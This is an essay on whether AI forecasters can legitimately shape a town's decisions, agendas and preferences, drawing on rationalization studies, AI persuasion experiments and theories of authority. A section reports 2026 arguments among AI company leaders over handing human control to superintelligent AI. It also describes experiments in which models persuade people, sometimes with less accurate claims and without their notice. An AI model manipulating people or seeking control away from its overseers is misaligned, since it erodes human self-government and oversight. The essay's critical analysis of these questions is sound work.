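Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, came close to testing whether a forecaster can influence what people want. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each survey began with an invented forecast, attributed to experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1%. The five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

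Republicans rated Bush as more desirable when the forecast favoured him and less desirable when it did not. They also rated Gore as more desirable when he seemed likely to win, which the researchers call a "sweet lemon" effect. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell and Bush slightly higher as Bush's chances rose, although the result for Bush was marginal (p = 0.07). Voters who supported neither party showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that people adjust their wants to the odds only when they care about the outcome.

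The second study asked 203 Stanford students about a change in tuition fees. Each student read that the university's trustees put the chance of the change at 20%, 50% or 80%. Some students read about an increase and others about a decrease, and the change was either small or very large. Students who read about a very large increase disliked it less when it was more likely, and those who read about a very large decrease found it less attractive when it was unlikely. For small changes, the stated chance made no difference.

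These results went against several reasonable predictions. Scarcity theory, for example, suggests that people want something more when it becomes harder to get, and voters sometimes rally to an underdog. But the evidence is limited. Each version of the election survey reached only about 17 Republicans and 23 Democrats, and each version of the tuition question about 17 students. The researchers also measured what people said moments after reading a forecast, which may not be what they wanted a week later.

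Another problem is that a forecast can contain information about how good an outcome would be. A Republican who reads that Gore is winning might infer that other voters have seen something in him. Kay and colleagues noticed this and used the trustees' intentions in the second study because these are not evidence of popular opinion. But students who read that trustees are 80% likely to raise fees might reasonably suppose that the university needs the money.

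No direct replication of these two studies in a large new sample appears to have come out. The closest later work is by Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested whether people think better of something when it stops being a prospect and becomes real. All three studies took place outside the laboratory, as the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* explains:

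- **Plastic bottles in San Francisco:** people who answered a survey on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more favourable to it than those who answered on the Tuesday before.
- **Smoking in Ontario:** smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios. Once a ban took effect there, they gave lower estimates of how much they had smoked in those places before. Smokers who answered again just before the ban did not change their estimates.
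- **Trump's inauguration:** Americans answered twice before the inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved afterwards, even among those who had preferred another candidate or disliked his performance on the day.

Everyone already expected these changes, so a prediction alone had not produced the full effect. Laurin found an extra shift when the outcome arrived, but does not deny that people also adjust to what they expect. In the harbour town, residents might warm to the port more when building starts than when the council publishes the 60% forecast. The inauguration study also found that attitudes improved as the presidency came to feel more real. A forecaster that people trusted completely might make a future feel real early, which would reduce the difference between the two moments, but none of these studies tested that.

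### AI systems that argue, and one that only answers

Recent experiments on AI and political attitudes are much larger, but most are about persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence helped too. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

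In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by around ten points.

A writing assistant can influence people more quietly. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had people write about subjects such as the death penalty while an AI offered sentence completions that favoured one side. The writers' own attitudes moved towards that side. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not help.

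These experiments leave little doubt that AI systems can change political attitudes, sometimes without people realising, but they do not show that a forecast can. The AI systems argued for a side or supplied words that favoured one, while a forecaster might only report that one side will probably lose. None of the three experiments tested whether changing the probability of an outcome changes how much people want it, so a survey of fewer than 300 people in 2000 is still more relevant to that question than a study of 77,000.

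In *'A dangerous proposition'*, an excerpt from the book *Predicted*, the sociologist Mona Sloane (2026) examines how AI is changing the ways people understand the world and collectively imagine the future. Collective imagination matters beyond individual attitudes because a steelworker can hardly want a worker-owned works if nobody in the town has ever described one. A survey about the council's three options would not reveal that this option was missing. The finding that different language models tend to offer the same few ideas gives some reason to worry that AI could narrow what people imagine, but it does not show that people who use the models have begun to imagine fewer futures. Showing that would require comparing the futures they can describe before and after years of use.

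### Giving up a plan and giving up a want

People should change what they do when they learn that a plan will fail. A forecaster that stops a union from spending its savings on a hopeless campaign has helped the union's members. If every such change counted as third-face power, honest information would be a form of domination, and the theory would imply that doctors are wrong to tell patients the truth.

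A forecast can change what people plan to do without changing what they want. Suppose the steelworkers' union values a smaller works at 100 and counts a campaign for it as a loss of 5 on the same scale. Without a campaign, the works has no chance. If a campaign would give it a 10% chance, the expected gain is 10 and the union should campaign. If the forecaster correctly predicts a 2% chance, the expected gain is only 2 and the union should stop. Its plan has changed, but it still values a smaller works at 100.

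Suppose that after a few years of hearing the 2% forecast, the members value the works at only 40. A new buyer then appears, and a campaign would again have a 10% chance. The expected gain is now 4, which is less than the cost, so the union does nothing. It would have campaigned if the members still valued the works as much as they originally did. An honest forecast that changes what people want can therefore keep affecting them after it stops being true.

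Trust makes the distinction harder to apply. Lukes was unsure whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because the persuader causes a change but the other person freely accepts the reasons. People who act on a trusted forecast without reading its reasons have not accepted those reasons. They may have good grounds for trusting the forecaster, which can justify changing a plan but gives them no reason to care less about what they planned for.

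This suggests a test, which combines Elster's distinction with the method of Kay and colleagues. Suppose somebody in the harbour town finally asks the forecaster about the smaller works, and it gives a 2% chance. Researchers could survey 300 steelworkers and show the forecast to half of them, chosen at random, before the questions and to the other half afterwards. Nobody would have to read an invented figure. The survey would ask two things:

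- How much would you want the smaller works, from 0 to 10, if it were certain to succeed, with these wages and this number of jobs?
- Would you give up one evening a week to campaign for it?

Spelling out the wages and jobs matters because workers might otherwise take a low chance as a sign that the works would be a bad employer. Suppose that workers who have not seen the forecast rate the works 8 on average, and 60% would campaign. If those who have seen it also rate the works 8 but only 20% would campaign, the forecast has changed their plans but not what they want. If they rate the works 5, they have probably also begun to want it less.

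A second survey would help if the chance later improved, for example because a buyer came forward. Workers who had learned something bad about the works would have no reason to want it more just because it had become more likely. If their average went back up to 8, the earlier fall probably reflected an adaptive preference. If it stayed at 5, they might have learned something or adapted more deeply, and the researchers would have to ask them why.

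Even a clear fall from 8 to 5 would not show that anyone had third-face power over the workers, since nobody may have chosen or foreseen the fall. The steel company would have this power if it commissioned the forecast and publicised it every month because it expected the figure to discourage the workers. A forecaster would also have it if it knowingly chose the one of two self-fulfilling figures that left the workers wanting less, though Lukes would look for the people behind that choice.

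Whether the change harmed the workers is a further question, and they are the best people to answer it. They could answer after seeing the evidence, hearing from towns that had kept smaller works, and discussing the question without the company or the council present. If they then said they were glad to have stopped hoping, an outsider would need a very good reason to disagree.

The test works less well for the town's school-leavers. A steelworker remembers wanting the works, but a school-leaver who grew up with the forecaster's figures may never have wanted a future it rated unlikely, leaving no earlier want to measure. Researchers would have to compare them with teenagers in similar towns that had not used a forecaster.

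## Legitimacy: accuracy, trust and the right to decide

If every resident of the harbour town agreed that the council should follow the forecaster, that would show they trust it, but they could still be wrong to let it decide what happens to the waterfront.

*Legitimacy* is the right to exercise a power. The sociologist Max Weber focused on people's belief in that right, because it helped explain why they obey. In *Economy and Society* (1922) he traced the belief to three sources: tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader, and respect for legally enacted rules. Trust in a forecaster's record does not quite fit any of them, although a town hall that consults its forecasting system because it always has is starting to rely on tradition.

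David Beetham objected in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that Weber's approach makes legitimacy look like good public relations. He asked instead whether power follows established rules, whether beliefs shared by the powerful and everyone else can justify those rules, and whether people show their consent, for example by voting. The council's power over the site probably passes this test. Its practice of letting a forecast decide does less well, because no rule provides for it and nobody voted for it. But Beetham's test still depends on what people believe, and third-face power may have shaped those beliefs. So an argument that the forecaster has a right to decide needs to hold even if nobody in the town believes it.

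### Advice and orders

Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority over belief, such as an engineer's, from practical authority over action, such as a harbour master's. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) defines practical authority as a power to impose duties at will, and notes that the duty can hold even when the order was a mistake. His definition excludes cases where people comply only to avoid punishment, or already had the duty, such as the duty not to murder.

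A record of accurate forecasts gives people reason to defer to a forecaster about what will happen, but deciding what to do also requires a judgement about values. Suppose two councillors both accept that the port has a 60% chance of meeting its jobs target and the campus 25%. One cares only about the target and backs the port. The other thinks a successful campus would be worth three times as much as a successful port, because it would keep young people in the town. She backs the campus, since 3 × 25 is more than 60. A more accurate forecaster could not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what each outcome is worth.

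The council could ask a better question, such as how likely residents are to be happy with each choice in 20 years. That would turn part of the value judgement into a prediction. But Laurin's studies of bans and an inauguration found that people tend to grow more favourable to whatever takes effect, so residents might end up happy with any of the three options.

### The case for following the forecaster

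The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered the most promising way to bridge this gap with his "service conception" of authority, which he developed in the 1980s and revisited in *The Problem of Authority* in 2006. It holds that authorities have a right to direct people only if they serve those people. Owens's summary in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* is that you may be more likely to do what you ought to do anyway if you let somebody else decide.

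Raz set two main conditions for legitimate authority. The first is that you comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by treating the authority's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons yourself. The second is that deciding the matter correctly is more important than deciding it for yourself, which is true of the dose of a medicine but not of whom to marry.

He also thought that a directive should replace your own judgement instead of being one more thing to weigh. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the council is right 60% of the time and the forecaster 80%, and that their errors are independent. If the council always follows the forecaster, it will be right 80% of the time. If it overrules the forecaster in half of their disagreements, with no special insight into which half, it will be right only 70% of the time.

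Raz wrote about people and institutions, but his conditions yield an argument for AI forecasters:

1. The forecaster predicts the results of the town's options more accurately than the town can.
2. So the town will achieve its own aims better by following the forecaster than by judging for itself.
3. On this question, deciding well matters more than deciding for oneself.
4. Whatever meets these conditions has legitimate authority over the people it serves.
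5. So the forecaster has legitimate authority over the town's choice.

The forecaster only has to be better than the alternative for this argument to work, and in some cases the argument is hard to resist. If a far more accurate system forecasts a flood, a mayor who delays the evacuation to exercise independent judgement risks other people's lives.

However, the forecaster's greater accuracy is a weaker reason to follow it than it seems, because a less accurate judge can still add information. The two judgements can be averaged if they are probabilities, though not if they are yes-or-no answers. Suppose the forecaster's figures are typically 10 percentage points out and the council's 15, with independent errors and no consistent bias. The best combined estimate gives the forecaster a weight of about 0.7 and is typically only about 8 points out. The council should then rely heavily on the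 forecaster but still give its own judgement some weight. This defence of human judgement weakens as the systems improve. If the forecaster's typical error fell to 3 points, the council's estimate would deserve a weight of only about 0.04.

### Why knowing best may not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts would apply even to a forecaster that nobody could improve on. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls the step from expertise to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies to somebody who really does know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more about medicine than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patients' consent.

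Estlund argues that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. If knowing the truth were enough to justify rule, followers of whichever religion is true could rule everyone who wrongly doubted them. Objections from the crazy or the vicious don't count. But a steelworker who suspects that the forecaster undervalues worker-owned firms is neither crazy nor vicious, so by his standard her doubt blocks the forecaster's claim to authority even if she is wrong.

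Majorities also give orders to people who disagree with them. Estlund granted this in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He said that bosses can be legitimate, but that knowing best does not make them so. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a far more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us".

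Estlund agrees that counting votes is not enough by itself, since tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally and nobody wants to make laws that way. He thinks democracy has authority because it is the best at finding good answers among the procedures that all reasonable people could accept. He compares it to a jury, whose verdict is binding within limits even when it is wrong, partly because trials do better than chance. Accuracy therefore still counts in a forecaster's favour. A council could use a forecaster as a court uses an expert witness, who may well persuade the jury but does not give the verdict.

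Jason Brennan's argument for expert rule, discussed in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, is that uninformed and irrational voters should not have power over other people. He does not claim that experts deserve power. His argument might justify restraining a council that ignored all evidence, but it would not show that the forecaster or its developer should take the council's place.

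Viehoff thinks Estlund's requirement has problems, such as how to decide which views are reasonable, and offers an objection that doesn't rely on it. Experts have authority over us only if obeying them makes up for our own unreliability. Obeying them won't do that if identifying the right expert is as hard as answering the question ourselves. Viehoff argues that it usually is that hard in politics, and that where it isn't, different citizens have reason to follow different experts, so no expert has authority over them all.

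AI forecasters do better on this test than most political experts because anyone can compare their scores. Someone who knows nothing about inflation can still find out which system has predicted it best. The test becomes harder when the systems disagree and people have no track record to help them choose between them, as when three systems gave answers of 5%, 61% and 98% to the same question about American democracy.

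Viehoff also distinguishes a duty to obey people because they are experts from a duty to obey whoever holds a certain office. He doubts that experts have a right to such offices, but sees nothing wrong with voters and lawmakers considering expertise when filling them. This leaves a good case for delegated forecasting. The British Parliament gave the Office for Budget Responsibility its role by law and can take it away, so ministers must respect that role even after a year of bad forecasts. A council could appoint an AI forecaster on similar terms. Refusing to delegate would not make the town more democratic, since councillors who had to estimate every tax receipt themselves would have little time for their constituents.

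### What a track record can show

The best AI systems have roughly matched professional forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The port's jobs target is ten years away, and language-model forecasters have not existed long enough to have a ten-year record.

Evidence from human forecasters suggests that long-range skill is possible but depends on the subject. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders.

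Even a ten-year record would need many cases to be informative. Suppose a system gave ten ports a 60% chance of success each when their true chance was 40%. Six or more would still succeed about 17% of the time, and the system would look accurate or even too cautious. With 100 ports, 60 or more would succeed less than once in 10,000 times, provided the ports succeeded or failed independently. They would not be independent if, for example, a slump in world trade made many of them fail together. The developer would also have replaced the system many times before the results came in.

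The forecaster's record is even harder to apply to the waterfront site because the site is a one-off. Somebody has to decide whether to compare it with all ports, ports in former steel towns, or ports that opened during a recession. The forecaster may have done well on one of these groups and badly on another.

A defender can fairly reply that Raz's condition is comparative and that the council's long-range judgement is just as untested. If neither has a long-range record, the forecaster's skill on short-range questions is some reason to prefer it. That is a reason to listen to the forecaster, but under Raz's condition anyone has a duty to obey it only if it actually has an advantage.

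Accuracy can't determine which forecast to publish when several would each come true once published, as 15% and 85% would for the port. Raz's theory can supply another reason, because authorities also serve people by coordinating them, as a law does when it makes everyone drive on the same side of the road. Announcing 85% would coordinate the investors, and much of the town might be grateful. But the forecaster would be choosing a future for the town, and a good record of prediction is not evidence that it chooses well. The university's governors, who want the site for a campus, would prefer that it announce 15%.

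### What the power is for, how it works and who holds it

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Power and AI* (2022), asks three questions about the power people exercise through AI: what they use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. Accuracy bears mainly on the results. A port with 1,000 jobs might be an excellent result even if the council hid the campus's figures to get it, or if a company that no resident elected wrote the question.

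Philosophers such as Richard Arneson would reply that nobody has a basic right to power over others, so who holds it should depend on results. On this view, if a private company's forecaster reliably gave the town better and fairer outcomes, it would not matter that nobody had elected it. This argument is more convincing for a single decision than for a lasting arrangement, because whoever holds the power can later use it for something else.

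In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher was concerned with how such power works. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He accepted that it might produce better decisions but, adapting Estlund's objection to rule by experts, argued that people can reasonably reject decisions they cannot understand or take part in. He considered ways to resist algocracy and ways to adapt to it, and was pessimistic about both.

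Critics of this worry suspect a double standard, because nobody can inspect a councillor's brain and her stated reasons may be rationalisations, whereas an AI forecaster at least lists its sources and can be asked the same question again with one fact changed. However, the forecaster's written reasoning may leave out what produced the figure, and councillors who have stopped reading that reasoning gain nothing from it. Voters can also question a councillor in public and then remove her. In the podcast by McBrien and colleagues, Véliz adds that people accused of a crime can argue with clear criteria and evidence but not with a prediction about what they will do. Forecasts about ports are easier to contest, since a critic can at least challenge the assumed cost of steel.

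Philip Pettit's theory of freedom concerns what the powerful could do, whether or not they do it. In the preface that Circus Bazaar published, Lukes describes this freedom as not depending on anybody's uncontrolled will. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. If the developer could lower the port's figure without anyone noticing, the town would depend on the developer's goodwill, and Pettit would call that domination even if the developer were scrupulously honest. The forecaster itself could not dominate the town unless it had a will of its own, because the theory concerns domination by agents.

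Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that a power hardly reduces anyone's freedom if its holder will almost certainly never use it. If the developer has a one in 10,000 chance of cheating the town, it seems odd to class the town with one whose developer takes bribes. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that no society can achieve Pettit's ideal, because a large enough group acting together could always overpower the rest. These objections make complete non-domination an unrealistic standard, but it still matters whether outsiders can check the developer's changes. A town that can't check them may also hesitate to criticise the developer, which is the sort of deference Pettit had in mind.

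### AI company leaders argue about a handover

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would increasingly control companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving Ball's personal views, suggests that competition could push human managers to step aside if they only slow a company down.

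On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely. This is the accuracy argument with much higher stakes. In Mills's account, these employees reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

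Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that society would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

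Rival executives had spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, in which he distinguished governing from completing tasks. He too called government by AI a terrible idea, for the same reason he opposes autocracy. Even if it led to better decisions, which he doubted, he said society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. His view of AI that drives cars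 or designs cancer drugs was "mixed". He said automation can save many lives but can also put people out of work, and AI that builds its own successors might improve faster than people can control.

He also accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). Axios stood by its report. In his post, Amodei defended an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but did not mention the one about life-critical cases.

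In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. The two companies' stated positions are therefore close. Both reject government by AI, and both sell systems that do more and more work unaided. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any AI company has a good plan for avoiding a handover, and thinks the only real alternative is not to build superintelligence.

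An AI forecaster's task can easily turn into governing. Estimating the port's chance of providing 1,000 jobs is a task. But if the town hall drops every option with a chance below 30%, the estimate also determines which options residents get to discuss, even though no one has announced a handover. The silent consensus that Ball describes is also a forecast. If enough people in the industry believe a handover is inevitable, they may stop looking for ways to avoid one, which would help make the forecast come true.

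## What legitimacy each face of power requires

Guidelines for officials who use AI often tell them to keep a "human in the loop". Helming and Marsh point out in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* that such advice often does not specify what the oversight should consist of. In the harbour town, councillors could check every figure and vote carefully on a list of options that the forecaster had written. They would control the vote, which is the first face of power, but not the agenda, which is the second.

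One safeguard cannot cover every face of power, because the faces differ in how easily the people affected can recognize a loss and object to it. The losers of a vote know what they have lost and can complain. People whose option never came up may not know that they had anything to complain about, and people whose wants have been changed may see no reason to complain. Nobody appears to have worked out what would make an AI forecaster's power legitimate for each face, so the requirements mostly have to be inferred from arguments about governments and from institutions that have faced similar problems.

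### Settling decisions: authorisation, reasons and appeal

A forecast can settle an open dispute, as it would under the government's 50% threshold for the port's grant. Someone the public can remove from office should authorise this use of the forecast before anyone knows the figure. The losing side should get reasons for the decision and be able to appeal to someone who can change it.

The timing matters because ministers who have already seen a median of 49% and a mean of 52% can decide whether the town gets its money by picking one of them. If they chose the median a year earlier, the town can at least see that nobody picked the method to defeat it. Tumin and Edelmann similarly argue that people now need to know not only who decided, but also who set the thresholds, who designed the means of overriding the system, and who remains accountable when it goes wrong. Kim and colleagues add that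 accountability requires somebody to first produce an account of what happened.

A by-law could do most of this by specifying the wording of the question, the version of the system, the method of combining forecasts and the date the permission expires. An appeal panel would hear complaints that the forecaster had misread the question or used an outdated steel price, but not complaints that its figure was unwelcome.

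European law already gives individuals some of these rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for human intervention in many important decisions that a machine makes alone, and can contest the result. In December 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's estimate of how likely someone is to repay a loan can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An agency therefore cannot always escape responsibility by saying it only supplied a probability. But these rights apply to decisions about the person who invokes them, so the steelworkers could not use them to contest a forecast about a port.

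Public registers of government AI tools, such as Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Records, cover more kinds of decision but reveal less about each. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* found them useful for learning which tools governments had bought or built, but limited in showing how those tools influence decisions. A register could list the town's forecaster but omit the fact that officials had stopped reading the reasons given for its forecasts.

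An appeal may also achieve little if the panel trusts the forecaster as much as the council does. Suppose the campus's supporters appeal against the 60% forecast for the port, and the panel would estimate 44% from the evidence alone. If its members see the forecast and move halfway towards it, as people in experiments often do, their estimate rises to 52% and the appeal fails. The panel should therefore record its own estimate before it sees the forecaster's. Even then, appeals take time, so when a typhoon is three days away, people can only challenge the rule afterwards, to change it for the next storm.

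### Choosing between self-fulfilling futures: the choice goes to the town

The port has two stable self-consistent forecasts, 15% and 85%, and the forecaster cannot use accuracy to decide which to publish. It should therefore report every self-consistent forecast it can find and let the people affected choose.

The town then needs a way to act on its choice, such as conditional pledges, in which each investor promises money only if enough others do. Some crowdfunding sites work similarly, with backers paying only if a project reaches its target. Since the port's tipping point comes when half the investors commit, the council would need binding pledges from slightly more than half of them. Nobody would have to hide the 15% forecast, because the pledges would remove the reason to fear it.

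The closest precedent for this problem is election polling, which may also affect the result it measures. Governments have mostly responded by restricting information rather than adding to it. The World Association for Public Opinion Research surveyed practitioners in 157 countries for *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2023* (2023). It found that 46% of the countries limited the publication of polls before elections and another 15% allowed no election polling at all. The median ban in Latin America lasts seven days, while half of the European countries with bans limit them to two or three days. Research Live (2023) reported that six countries had bans of 30 days or more.

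According to ODIHR, the human rights and elections office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, constitutional rulings led to shorter bans in Canada and France, covering polling day in Canada and the last 24 hours before the vote in France. *Freedom to Conduct Opinion Polls*, by the pollsters' associations ESOMAR and WAPOR, argues that bans conflict with the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. Bans also keep polls from the public when polls are most accurate, while a rich campaign can still commission its own.

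Disclosure is a milder remedy. The Carter Center, which observes elections, suggests that anyone publishing a poll should have to give its source and other relevant information. This seems better for the harbour town, because a ban on publishing the port's forecast would still let every bank buy one for a few dollars. The school-leavers would know less than the banks, whose decisions would still shape their future.

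Still, a list of possible futures is not neutral. A newspaper may put only the 15% in its headline. Investors may also react differently to the whole list than to any one figure, in which case all the figures could be wrong. It is also unclear who should choose. If the port takes trade from another harbour 30 miles along the coast, people there are affected too but have no vote in the town.

### Agenda control: an open list with names on it

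Legitimate agenda control requires that affected people can add questions and options, and that the council publishes the whole list with the name of whoever wrote each item. Dahl's later work supports the first requirement. His study of New Haven counted only open decisions, but in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he argued that citizens in an ideal democracy have final control over the agenda. Extending this to the questions put to a forecaster is an inference, but a small one, because an option without a forecast can easily drop out of a debate that depends on forecasts.

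Letting citizens into the discussion is not enough for legitimacy if officials have already framed it. Many governments have set up citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and make recommendations. Pfeffer argues in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies* that those who set an assembly's agenda have substantial power, because they select the issues and can frame them in ways that favour some solutions.

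The best-known attempt to give that power to citizens is in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants and its own parliament. Since 2019 it has had a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former members of its citizens' assemblies. The council chooses the topics, and a new assembly then considers each one. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* describes the original design as leaving the agenda completely to citizens.

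The arrangement has since changed in two ways. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Ostbelgien Model* that a topic from the public originally needed 100 signatures, but the parliament dropped this requirement because few proposals met it. At least one of the chosen topics must now come from the parliament's Bureau, where the political groups set their own agenda. Politicians reasonably wanted advice on matters they were about to decide, but Velghe and colleagues warn that somebody should watch how much control the parliament takes back.

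Choosing the topic did not give citizens control of the result. The assemblies' recommendations are not binding, though politicians must explain what they do with each one. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, traced the 44 recommendations of the first two assemblies, on care and inclusive education:

| Response from politicians | Care | Inclusive education |
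|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 | 6 |
| Support with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
| Support with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| "Exists already" | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 9 |

Some of the major changes reversed the original idea. Other proposals fell outside the region's legal powers, and the pandemic had disrupted both assemblies. Later assemblies had some clear successes. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) reports that in 2022 one assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, and that a total ban took effect in 2025 after a later group argued for it.

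Paris has gone further by letting its permanent assembly of 100 residents write a draft resolution and have it put to the city council. One group worked on homelessness for eight months and held about 30 hearings, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*. The council adopted the resulting bill in July 2024. In *From Recommendations to Implementation*, Chwalisz calls this the first time a major political body directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly.

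The harbour town could give a similar panel control over the questions for its forecaster. At $8 each, 500 forecasts would cost only $4,000, but discussing each one for five minutes would take almost 42 hours, so the panel would have to choose which ones the town discusses. A panel chosen by lot has no obvious stake in the choice, but it may include nobody who knows the steelworks. If steelworkers are 5% of adults, a random panel of 24 has about a 29% chance of including none (0.95²⁴).

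Giving every resident the right to add an option would help, but Ostbelgien's experience with signatures suggests that few people may use it. That is a serious weakness, because a list open to everyone looks complete, and officials can then blame the steelworkers for not coming forward.

### Non-decisions: disclosing what nobody modelled

People cannot ask for a forecast of an option they do not know was left out. The council and the developer hold the records, so they should have the duty to reveal omissions, rather than the people whose options have disappeared. This is inferred from the dispute over Gary's air, where researchers had to reconstruct what the company's silence had prevented. Kim and colleagues make the same point about AI companies, arguing that making power easier to see and understand also makes it easier to contest.

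A useful disclosure would be specific. For the waterfront, it might state that the system generated 40 uses for the site and dropped 37 of them, that it had almost no data on worker-owned steelworks, and that it assumed no change in national steel policy. It would also list any option a resident asked for but an official refused to include.

US environmental regulations issued in 1978 imposed a similar duty on federal agencies, which had to compare their large projects with reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and briefly explain why they had eliminated others. The government withdrew those regulations in 2025, though federal law still requires agencies to consider alternatives. The regulations put many options on the record, but agencies could sometimes get around them by defining a project's purpose so narrowly that only their preferred option would satisfy it. Asking which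 use of the site will provide 1,000 jobs could exclude alternatives in the same way.

Outside auditors can find gaps that the developer has missed or would rather not mention. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) describes how the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots before the parliamentary election of October 2025. The chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and presented an inaccurately polarised political landscape. In a second test, before the municipal elections of March 2026, they recommended local parties much less often than national ones, probably because they had less information about the local parties. Small parties can lose out in this way even if no company intends it. The regulator warned voters against using chatbots for voting advice, which one in ten Dutch citizens had been planning to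 do in 2025.

Rival forecasters are the third part of the remedy. They need different sources and methods as well as different brands, because language models often overlook the same things. The council could set aside a small budget for groups it had left out, so that the steelworkers could commission a forecast or pay a human specialist to write one.

A sceptic will object that disclosure misses the most important omissions, because a developer can list the options its system dropped but not those that never occurred to anyone. Disclosures may also become pages of standard warnings that nobody reads. These limits are a good reason to pair disclosure with audits and rival forecasters, but even all three together could miss a future that the whole society has trouble imagining.

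### Preference shaping: Williams's principle

The best starting point for the third face is *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. He thought that the first task of politics is to secure order, protection and trust. Rulers who keep order through terror are part of the problem they were supposed to solve, so a state that claims authority over people owes each of them a justification. But a state can also use its power to make people accept its justification. Williams therefore added what he called the critical theory principle, which is that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

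Williams was writing about coercive power, and a forecaster does not coerce anyone. But Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, quotes a broader version of his principle from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*. It holds that if people learn they accept a moral claim only because somebody's power made them accept it, they have no reason to keep accepting it. Aytac reads the principle as a test of reasoning more than of morality, because it rules out circular justification. This version can apply to a trusted forecaster, although neither philosopher applied it to one.

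Some of the harbour town's trust is not circular, because it began with good forecasts of tax receipts and building costs, which the forecaster could do little to influence. That record gives residents a reason to believe similar forecasts, but it does not entitle the forecaster to influence what they hope for, just as patients who trust a doctor's diagnosis have not asked the doctor to choose their ambitions.

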